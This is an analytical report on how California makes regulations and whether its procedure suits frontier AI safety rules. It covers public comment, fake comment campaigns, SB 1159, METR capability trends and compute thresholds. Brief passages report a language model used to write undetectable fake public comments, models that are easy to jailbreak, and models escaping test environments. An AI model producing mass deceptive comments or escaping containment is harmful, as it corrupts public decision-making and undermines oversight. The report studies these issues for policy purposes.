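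The council's definition covers software that facilitates a human decision as well as software that makes one, a breadth that the privacy agency abandoned. Being covered by the council's rules adds fairly little burden beyond record-keeping for an employer that doesn't discriminate, but being covered by the privacy rules would have required notices, opt-outs and responses to individual requests. A broad definition is easier to defend when employers already had the duty attached to it.

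The council opened its formal process in May 2024, and its rules took effect about 16 months later, three months longer than the privacy rules took. The council's final text dates from March 17, 2025, 198 days before the rules took effect. For the privacy rules, 237 days passed between the revised text and the date they took effect. The wording stayed essentially the same during both periods.

The privacy agency cites the council's final text as the model for a clause in its own definition. The clause excludes ordinary tools from the rules unless they replace human decisions.

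### Self-driving vehicles

The California DMV's rules on self-driving vehicles are the closest precedent for regulating the safety of an AI system that keeps changing. A company needs the department's permission to test these vehicles on public roads and further permission to deploy them commercially. The department has taken major versions of the rules through the procedure twice, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones* gives most of the dates.

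The first of these rulemakings allowed testing without a driver in the vehicle. The DMV released a draft in December 2015, held workshops, and published its formal notice in March 2017. It revised the text twice and sent the file to OAL on January 11, 2018. OAL approved the rules 30 working days later, on February 26, and the DMV could start approving applications on April 2.

The second rulemaking produced the rules in force today. The DMV circulated a draft in August 2024 and opened the formal process on April 25, 2025. After a public hearing in June, it took almost six months to release a revised text in December. It revised the text again in January 2026, and OAL approved the rules on April 28, 2026. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that some provisions took effect immediately and that others would follow over the next months.

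| Measure | Privacy rules | Driverless testing rules | Current vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public work before the notice | 651 days | 450 days | 238 days |
| Notice to OAL approval | 304 days | 353 days | 368 days |
| Rounds of 15-day changes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OAL approval | September 22, 2025 | February 26, 2018 | April 28, 2026 |

The time from notice to approval is close to a year in every column. These agencies had different subjects, opponents and levels of experience, so the one-year limit on sending a file to OAL probably explains the similarity. Agencies tend to use most of that year, particularly if they must answer hundreds of comments. The time spent before the notice varies much more, and the DMV needed about half as long the second time.

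The current rules opened California's roads to self-driving vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, describes stricter requirements for all manufacturers on permits, reporting and enforcement. Companies must also produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Heavy trucks also need up to 500,000 miles of testing. Robotaxi companies must still satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission separately.

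Permits give the DMV more flexibility than a fixed standard would. When a company improves its driving software, it can submit new evidence, and the DMV can judge the application without rewriting the regulation. The regulation must state what evidence the company needs, but it doesn't have to specify how good the software will be.

Yet the same case shows that a restriction can stay in place long after the reason for it has gone. The ban on heavy trucks lasted eight years after the DMV first allowed driverless testing. The DMV's list of milestones has no rulemaking step between December 2019, when OAL approved rules for delivery vehicles, and August 2024. The procedure took up only about one of the eight years. For the rest, the DMV hadn't formally started, whether because trucks weren't ready, it had other priorities or it was wary of the opposition. An AI agency could leave an outdated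 threshold in place for similar reasons, even if the procedure were much quicker.

### How far the comparison reaches

None of these rules is a capability rule like those California is now considering for frontier models. The privacy rules depend on how a business uses software, and the employment rules on whether it discriminates. The vehicle rules come closer, but they cover one task, driving, and a mile of testing means much the same from year to year. No agency in these cases had to defend a passing score on a test of AI abilities, or replace the test when every new model passed it.

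The evidence would also be different. Companies must report self-driving car collisions to the DMV, so regulators can compare companies' records. A frontier model that could help someone cause a catastrophe might have no record of harm beforehand, so the agency would have to rely on test results and expert opinion.

At the privacy board's last meeting, board member Brandie Nonnecke asked what would happen if a model kept learning after its risk assessment and began to use sensitive data in unintended ways. Staff answered that a business must update its assessment within 45 days of a material change and review it at least every three years. Nonnecke thought three years was a long time. Urban added that the consumer and the company might both miss the change if the company didn't look for it. The board adopted the rule anyway and promised to monitor it. An agency could hardly accept that answer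 for a frontier model that can find and exploit security flaws.

The politics may differ too. The privacy rules initially covered about 52,000 businesses in nearly every industry, so the opposition was broad, and the governor sided with it. Safety standards for frontier developers would bind a handful of companies, and Newsom's administration has itself recommended them. That should mean fewer comments and somewhat less pressure to narrow the rules. But each of those companies would have the resources to submit hundreds of pages of technical objections.

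## Who takes part in public comment, and does it change the rules?

The comment period is partly for long technical objections from AI companies. Agencies take comments to learn facts they lack, to give people a hearing before a rule binds them, and to build a record that OAL and the courts can check. A comment can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A rideshare driver's account of losing work because of an app may contain no new facts, but the driver should still get a hearing. A comment written entirely by software may identify a real flaw in a safety test, even though nobody is asking to be heard.

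### What developers know and agencies don't

Collecting information matters more for AI rules than for most others, because developers hold most of the technical evidence. An air quality agency can measure pollution itself. An agency regulating AI can test models that are already on sale, but before a release it usually has to rely on the developer's findings. For example, the invented rule required an outside security review for any model scoring 40 percent or more on CyberTest. Outsiders could help judge the test, but only developers would know how their unreleased models score, or how much the scores rise with better tools and more attempts.

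Commenting is voluntary, and a company can choose which results to send. It will tend to send the ones that help its case, and a small agency may not notice what is missing.

Confidentiality adds to the problem, because the agency's file is public. A developer that regards its test results as trade secrets will probably withhold them or describe them vaguely, and the agency can't easily base a rule on evidence the public hasn't seen. SB 53 creates the same difficulty by exempting developers' incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of the reports from 2027. Another agency could cite those summaries in a rulemaking, but commenters couldn't check the underlying incidents.

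If the agency took the 40 percent threshold from one company's study, the public file would also let a rival company or a safety group find that out, look for errors and object. They would not have that chance if the company shared the study in a private meeting.

### Who comments, and whose comments change rules

Most of the research on commenters concerns federal agencies. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 30 rules that federal labor and transportation agencies issued between 1994 and 2001, along with nearly 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether each comment asked for more regulation or less, and compared the proposed rules with the final ones.

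In Yackee and Yackee's study, businesses and their trade associations submitted about 57 percent of the comments, and public interest groups submitted about 6 percent. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, and the study found no similar tendency for other commenters. Business influence grew with businesses' share of the comments.

An earlier study, Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), reached a milder conclusion after examining 11 rules at three federal agencies. Businesses dominated the comments at two of the agencies, but Golden found no undue business influence on the final rules. With so few rules, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

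Businesses may do much of their persuading before comment begins. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied about 90 federal standards for toxic air pollution. Industry supplied 81 percent of the comments. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its proposals, its files recorded on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. The agency had therefore heard industry's case and drafted its proposals with it in mind before the public could comment.

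Wealthier organizations seem to have more influence on rules partly because they can pay for better comments. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, a working paper by Carpenter, Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues (2021), examined financial rules written after the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment, and their wording was more likely to appear in the final rules. Their comments were also more technical, which explained part of the advantage.

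This finding makes the charge of bias harder to judge. An agency that changes a rule because a company found a real mistake in it is using the procedure as intended. An agency may also propose a stricter rule than it wants, expecting to weaken it later, and comparing the draft with the final rule would then overstate the influence of the comments. The studies show fairly clearly that commenters are not representative of the people a rule affects, but none can show what an agency would have done if nobody had commented.

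### How far the findings apply to California

The findings about participation probably apply well to California, since businesses have much the same reasons to comment in Sacramento as in Washington. The findings about early contact probably do too, because the California APA puts few limits on whom an agency meets before it gives notice of a proposed rule. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions fit the pattern, as nearly every major change after the first comments reduced what businesses had to do.

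Businesses may not have the same influence over AI safety rules. The federal rules that Yackee and Yackee studied were mostly obscure, while mandatory standards for frontier models would attract news coverage from the start. California agencies must also respond to every relevant objection, and OAL checks whether they did, while federal courts expect agencies to answer only significant comments. A small nonprofit therefore has a better chance of getting an explanation in California, though the agency can explain why it disagrees and leave the rule unchanged.

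"Business" is also a less useful category for AI. Firms that verify models would earn more under stricter rules, and a bank that buys an AI model may want its supplier to do more testing. Some safety groups have staff who can run technical evaluations, which public interest groups often could not do for the federal standards on toxic air pollution. The imbalance in AI may be more between a few frontier developers and everyone without access to their unreleased models than between business and everyone else.

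### Fake comments

The number of comments is a weak guide to public opinion even when every comment is genuine, because organized groups can submit comments more easily than other people. Cheap software for generating fake comments has made the number nearly useless.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, and most of the marketing firms involved had fabricated people's consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. Three of the marketing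 firms later paid a total of $4.4 million to settle with New York.

The FCC repealed the rules that December, and a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019. The fake comments probably had little effect on the decision, but they made it harder to tell what real people had written.

Investigators could find many of the fake net neutrality comments by looking for repeated phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, tested whether a language model could write fakes without that weakness. Weiss trained a model on past comments about Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and used it to write new ones about a proposed change to Idaho's program. Weiss then used software to submit 1,001 of them through the federal comment website over four days, and they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the proposal. Weiss reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal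 Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) that people who tried to tell the machine-written comments from real ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The model wrote less well than any free chatbot does now. Weiss told the officials about the test, and they removed the comments.

### Two campaigns in California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for much of Southern California, considered phasing out gas-powered appliances. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, and the board rejected it. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of later legislation by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the Los Angeles Times' account that a public affairs consultant had sent the messages through a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy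 platform". When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't sent the emails.

Three denials prove that some of the emails were false, but they don't show how many. Some people may have agreed to have a message sent for them and forgotten about it. The evidence that the emails changed the vote is also indirect, and it comes mostly from people inside the agency. They noted that an agenda item normally draws fewer than half a dozen comments. The board would therefore certainly have noticed 20,000.

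The San Francisco Chronicle later investigated a similar campaign aimed at the Bay Area's air district. Residents told the newspaper they had never sent the comments submitted under their names, and one called the letter a forgery.

Regional air districts aren't state agencies, so the California APA's rulemaking procedure doesn't cover them and OAL doesn't review their rules. The APA's requirement that agencies answer objections in writing would have offered some protection, since 20,000 comments repeating a few points would have left only those points to answer. But several state regulators, including the Air Resources Board and CalPrivacy, also have voting boards, whose members may be influenced by news coverage and politicians.

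Federal evidence suggests that agency staff mostly discount mass comment campaigns. Steven Balla and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the Flood?*, found that the EPA was less likely to change a rule in response to a mass campaign than in response to other comments. Mass campaigns may therefore have more influence on elected or appointed board members than on the officials who write the rule.

### What volume costs

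An agency has to read every comment before it knows which ones it can group together. If 20,000 emails arrive and each takes two minutes to read and sort, the work takes about 670 hours, or four months of one employee's time. If the emails make only five distinct points, the agency can then answer all of them in a few pages.

Now suppose one developer submits a document with 200 objections, each of which takes three hours to research and answer. The agency needs 600 hours, nearly as many as for the 20,000 emails, and grouping won't help because the objections are all different. The work also requires the agency's best technical staff, who have little time to spare during the year the agency has to finish a rule.

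An agency could reduce the work of sorting comments by using a language model to group those that make the same point in different words, and having staff check a sample of each group. Letting the model write the replies would be riskier, because an official who signed 200 of them without studying them would have trouble defending one that got an important objection wrong.

A single AI-generated comment can still be valuable. If a model finds a mistake in a proposed safety test, the agency should want to know. Problems arise when a commenter can produce objections far faster than the agency can evaluate them.

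### SB 1159

California has enacted a law on machine-written comments, Senate Bill 1159 by state senator Christopher Cabaldon. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0, and the Senate approved the final version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The law amends several acts on public access to government. For rulemaking, the important change is a new section of the California APA, section 11342.575, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces. The section excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from terms such as "person", "interested person" and "member of the public". An AI agent acting on its own therefore has no right to request a hearing or petition for a new regulation. The Legislature's findings specifically mention automated petitions.

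People may still use AI to help them take part, for example to draft a comment or overcome a disability, as long as "the volume and frequency" of their activity is reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by one person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed this clause to separate helpful uses of AI from fraud.

Another new section, 8319, prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It covers local agencies as well as state ones, so a campaign that used AI to forge residents' emails to an air district would break the law. The section sets no penalty of its own.

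SB 1159 will probably have only a modest effect on rulemaking. According to the committee's analysis, agencies already weren't treating AI systems as people. The law also lets agencies check for AI with the "disclosure verification" tools that large AI companies must provide under an earlier statute. But the committee describes those tools as detecting generated images, audio and video, and most comments on regulations are text.

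The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also records objections from two civil liberties groups. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would be deciding which comments came from humans without any clear criteria, and might have to invade people's privacy to find out. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could label a person an AI and ignore their comment. If the commenter turned out to be human, the agency would have failed to answer a relevant objection, and under the California APA that could give OAL a reason to return the rule. Answering every comment that makes a new point, even one that seems to come from an AI, would be safer but would save the agency very little work.

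The law also doesn't address the 200-objection problem. The Legislature's findings treat legally recognized entities as legitimate participants, and the new section doesn't limit how much a company may submit under its own name. A frontier developer with a real interest in a safety standard could have its own models draft hundreds of distinct objections to it, have a lawyer check them, and submit them openly.

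A legislature could reduce this burden by letting agencies set page limits or require commenters to identify their main objections. Either change would have a drawback, since a limit strict enough to restrain a developer's comments might also exclude a detailed safety analysis.

### Working groups and Engaged California

California is also gathering views on AI outside the comment process. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards for AI verifiers. Separately, the state consulted the public through Engaged California, an online program for discussing policy.

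Working groups suit technical questions because members can ask one another to explain a result, and the agency can test a rough idea on them before it commits to a draft. A comment period allows little of this exchange, because most people write only once and the agency replies only at the end. Engineers from competing companies can also correct one another's claims about a test, but they may share an interest in keeping the test easy. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, so the groups will have little time for debate before the governor's May deadline unless the agency convenes them early.

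Engaged California puts much broader questions to a much wider public. The state modeled it on Taiwan's online consultations and first piloted it after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), that pilot led to 19 recommendations for government action, and another drew more than 2,500 ideas from about 1,450 state employees.

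The AI consultation was the first open to every resident. An online questionnaire about AI and work ran from May 7 to July 2, 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state then invited a smaller group, chosen to reflect the California workforce, to live discussions. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part in total, or roughly one Californian in 14,500.

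The governor's office announced the report on October 13. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box", and another suggested testing models for bias before release.

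These are reasonable priorities for a legislator, but they are little help to an official who must choose a test and a passing score. The questionnaire was about jobs and the economy, and it closed 11 weeks before Newsom's September order on AI safety. The participants volunteered, so the results can't show what Californians in general think. Choosing a balanced discussion group helps, but its members could come only from people who had already signed up.

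The program has experience handling large numbers of comments. Government Technology reports that staff use a language model to find themes in the responses and sort them for the final report. In the state employee pilot, the Office of Data and Innovation, which runs the program, gave up on ranking ideas because its data didn't suit rankings. According to the office's *How we used AI*, the team also keeps a record of its prompts and model versions so that others can audit the work. A rulemaking agency that sorted comments with AI would benefit from keeping the same records, since it might have to show a court how it had grouped the comments.

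| | Formal comment | SB 813 working groups | Engaged California's AI consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone | People the agency invites | Any resident, then a selected group |
| What they discuss | The text of a proposed rule | Standards, procedures and criteria for verifiers | AI's effect on work and what the state should do |
| What the state must produce | An answer to each relevant objection | A report to the Legislature | A public report |

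Engaged California will continue under the next governor, because a law putting the program in statute was filed on September 19 (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026). Under the bill as described in May, lawmakers and the Government Operations secretary would help choose topics (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *AB 2103*, 2026). They could pick AI safety standards and hold the discussions before an agency drafts its rule, when the public's views on how much risk to accept could still shape it. The agency could then list the resulting report among the documents it relied on, and anyone who thought the report misrepresented the public's views could object during the comment period.

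## Is the procedure too slow for rules about AI capabilities?

Formal rulemaking in California takes about six months at best and often more than a year. Whether that is too slow for AI depends on how quickly each rule goes out of date and how much of the delay the procedure causes.

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. METR uses the results to calculate each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

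### How far models move during one rulemaking

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. In six months, it roughly triples.

| Period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, from filing the notice to legal force | 6 | 3 times |
| Longest an agency may take from its notice to sending OAL the file | 12 | 10 times |
| Privacy agency's ADMT rules, from notice to legal force | 13.3 | 13 times |

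Suppose an agency proposed a rule when the best public models could handle 27-hour tasks. At this pace, models would handle tasks of about 86 hours, or two working weeks, by the time a simple rule took effect. If the rulemaking took as long as the one on ADMT, they would handle tasks of about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks.

The estimated doubling time may be off, but probably not by enough to change this picture. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error of that size would put a year's growth between 8 and 13 times. The rate could also be different if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias the analyst could not test for.

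This pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results, took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate still works out at 10 times a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

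### What a longer time horizon means for a safety rule

A model with a time horizon ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous, and may not even be much more capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people, and barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

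The 50 percent success rate is also a poor match for many safety questions. A criminal who can run a model a hundred times may need it to succeed only once, so the model can be dangerous on tasks well beyond its time horizon.

A regulator would have trouble using the time horizon as a legal trigger, because the exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a regulation covered models with a time horizon of 20 hours or more, a model measured at 20 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 9 to 46 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress, so two honest testers could disagree for months about whether a developer's models had reached the threshold.

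AI progress has also been uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers automatically.

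METR's trend is probably a fair guide to how quickly a rule on hacking would become outdated, because breaking into a computer is a software task with a clear result. It is probably a worse guide for a cap on recursive self-improvement, because designing a better model depends partly on judgment about which research directions to pursue.

Even so, AI's weak judgment doesn't seem to have stopped it from speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a separate METR assessment of Anthropic. The assessment found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research.

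Some critics doubt that test results carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of growth at METR's rate.

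If Naam is right, agencies have more time than the chart suggests. But they couldn't count on all of it, because attackers, unlike office workers, can choose the tasks that suit a model best.

Even with these doubts, evidence ages during a rulemaking, because the test results in an agency's file describe the models that existed when researchers ran the tests. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires.

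### Computing power and other numerical triggers

Many AI rules define whom they cover by a number, such as an amount of computing power, a company's revenue or a test score. A computing-power threshold may go out of date more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that training efficiency has often doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using half as many operations 16 months later, and a tenth as many after about four and a half years. During a rulemaking as long as the one on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the number of operations needed would fall by about 44 percent. An agency could allow for that by proposing a lower threshold at the start.

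A developer may also use much less computing without waiting for gradual improvements. Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law's threshold would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that these models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests concerned weak safeguards, not dangerous abilities, so they show only that a model below the threshold can raise serious safety concerns.

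The gap between the rules and AI capabilities may widen. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), points out that developers increasingly use computing power to run models, and a limit on training doesn't count that use. Developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. This makes it harder to say how much computing a model took.

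Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a computing threshold should not be used alone. They think it works best as an easily applied first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. They recommend choosing the final trigger to fit the rule's purpose. A rule against misuse might depend on tests of dangerous abilities, and a rule against widespread disruption might depend on how many people use a model.

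The most relevant measures are available last. A company can estimate computing power in advance, but it has no test results until the model exists and can't measure the effect on the public until after release. A rule that required precautions during training couldn't depend on a finished model's test score, which is a good reason to keep the computing threshold despite its flaws.

Bommasani and colleagues also caution against general measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential model. They accept a size threshold if it is meant to protect startups, so SB 53's $500 million revenue test is defensible on those grounds. The test will go out of date as the industry's finances change, which has little to do with what the newest model can do.

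Their most demanding recommendation is that the state should be able to change the metric as well as the threshold. Developers could fairly object that this makes planning difficult. A company might spend a year preparing a model that falls below the computing threshold, only to find that a new ability test covers it. Under the California APA, an agency that replaced one measure with another would have to propose the change publicly, which would give the company notice but also slow the change.

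### Required tests

Rules that name a particular test become outdated fastest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build harder ones as models improved. Three doublings, which take about 11 months, would raise a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 to eight hours by about February 2026.

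If a California agency had proposed a test in March 2025 whose longest tasks took people eight hours, and the rulemaking had taken as long as the one on ADMT, the best models would have been completing half of those longest tasks more than two months before the rule took effect. Under the six-month calendar, the agency could have used the test for a little under five months before the best models reached that level.

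An agency could build a harder test, but for the test to last a year after a six-month rulemaking, it would need room for 18 months of progress, which is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. From a starting point of 27 hours, the longest tasks would have to take a skilled person about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The agency would also have to pay people to attempt the tasks to find out how long they take.

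A test that every new model passes can still be useful if passing it shows a real danger. If models that pass can break into a hospital's network, the state should want an outside review of each one. The test is no longer enough when regulators need to tell models apart, for instance because there are too few reviewers to examine them all.

### Duties of process

Rules that require companies to assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents take the longest to go out of date, because companies fill in much of the detail. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can replace an obsolete test in its safety framework without anyone amending the law.

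Even these duties depend on definitions that can become outdated, as SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident did within nine months. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested starting with narrow reporting criteria and considering whether to let agencies widen them as they learned from the reports. The Legislature instead fixed the definition in the statute.

The larger weakness is that a company can follow its own framework faithfully even if the framework requires very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law also has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

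Mandatory outside testing would address much of this problem. A regulation could require a company to hire an independent tester and act on the findings but, like SB 813, let the tester choose the tests. Such a regulation would go out of date much more slowly than one that named a test.

### Does procedure make rules slow?

Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for the theory that procedural demands stop agencies from making or revising rules. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), borrowed the word from medicine at a conference in 1990. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, set out the full argument two years later.

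McGarity argued that federal courts, presidents and Congress had added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies delayed rules, abandoned them, never started them or turned to informal substitutes. He mainly blamed the courts, because judges had begun to demand detailed explanations and agencies therefore spent much of their time building a record that could survive a lawsuit. Richard Pierce, another law professor, reasoned that an agency would rarely make rules if it expected each one to take five to ten years and have only an even chance of surviving in court.

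Studies covering large numbers of rules have mostly found little evidence for this theory. If it does hold in California, it is a problem for capability rules, which need revising more often than most.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers the rules that the U.S. Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. Yackee and Yackee, who also wrote the study of business influence on comments, compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years that followed. They found that the evidence for ossification was "mixed at best" and that the department still issued large numbers of rules fairly quickly in the later period. A fellowship program of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, paid for part of the research.

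Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though the effect seemed to weaken or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time.

Other researchers have tested parts of the theory. William Jordan, whose work the 2012 study describes, looked at 61 rules that a federal appeals court sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In all but five cases, the agency recovered at least part of what it had originally achieved. Connor Raso examined whether five agencies were replacing rules with guidance and found that, on average, they issued only about 8 significant guidance documents for every 100 rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found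 barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

*Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025), a survey of 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states, is the research closest to California's situation. It reports that state agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly, and concludes that fears about procedural oversight may be exaggerated.

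Pierce replies to the Interior study that researchers need a standard for how long is too long. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce proposes relying on people who know what each agency needs to do its job, and notes that many of them consider ossification a serious problem. A standard matters especially for AI, because a rule that takes a year may be quick compared with other rules and still be too slow for a subject whose main measure of progress grows tenfold in that time.

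The averages may also hide long delays to the kinds of rules that matter most here. Yackee and Yackee accept that procedure seems to have badly delayed some federal rules, including the workplace safety agency's long and unsuccessful attempt to set ergonomics standards. Many of Interior's rules concern subjects such as hunting and grazing on federal land. A safety standard for frontier models would be costly, technical and disputed, so it would probably resemble the ergonomics standards more than those rules.

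The Interior study timed rules only from the published proposal to the final version, so an agency that hesitated for five years before proposing a rule would look no slower than one that hesitated for five weeks. The study also counted proposals, which should reveal a general reluctance to propose rules, but not which rules an agency wanted to make and didn't.

### The time before the notice

In California, much of the delay comes before the formal procedure starts. More than 60 percent of the time the privacy agency spent on its rules on automated decision-making technology came before it published its notice. The ban on heavy self-driving trucks lasted eight years, and the formal procedure took about one of those years.

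Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The California APA caused none of that delay, since no agency had the power to set safety standards for frontier models. At the current rate measured by METR, AI time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years.

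The procedure may still cause some of the slow preparation, because its one-year limit encourages agencies to do much of the work beforehand. The available cases don't show how much of the early delay comes from this and how much from inexperience or politics. The Department of Motor Vehicles halved its preparation time for its latest vehicle rules even though the procedure hadn't become easier, so experience probably explains some of the reduction.

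*A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, and faster still when a statute set a deadline. Democrats control both the Legislature and the governorship in California, so an AI agency with a firm statutory deadline might move faster than the privacy agency did.

### Would statutes be quicker?

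A statute doesn't have to go through the rulemaking procedure, and the Legislature sometimes moves quickly. Bommasani and colleagues published their final report on June 17, 2025, and SB 53, which drew on it, took effect 198 days later, on January 1, 2026. The formal steps for a simple regulation take about that long, but legislators were already working on SB 53 when the report came out.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider the states the best bet for fast, decisive action on AI. They think it possible that California could introduce and pass a cap on recursive self-improvement early in 2027. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature from January on the November recommendations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford acknowledge that none of this is certain, and SB 1047 passed both houses and still did not become law.

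Making revisions through legislation is much less convenient. The Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027. If it recommends a new computing threshold, and lawmakers pass the change and the governor signs it that autumn, the change would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the report's due date. An agency with the power to change the threshold could do it in about half that time and could start in any month.

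Statutes are most useful for setting the first standards quickly, while an agency is better placed to keep them current. SB 53's thresholds are set in the statute, so updating them requires the legislature to amend it, which is slower.

### Whether to set standards now

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers risk acting before they know enough or after it is too late. The dilemma comes from the same mismatch in speed. They propose using laws like SB 53 to produce evidence by having companies disclose the reasons for their safeguards. They don't think this is enough in the long run, and they also want stronger testing, better information on serious incidents and a response to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

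This approach fits the California APA well, because an agency needs evidence to show that a rule is necessary. But gathering evidence takes time. An agency that waited for the state's first summaries of incident reports, due in 2027, before drafting would struggle to put a rule into force before 2028. By then its evidence would be about models from 2026. Some lessons would still apply to newer models, such as the need to keep AI agents off the public internet during testing, but test scores would not.

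Supporters of binding standards argue that the state already has enough evidence to act. The governor's November announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It warns that such incidents could become more common, and that people could lose sight of and control over AI development. ARI points out that even Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough".

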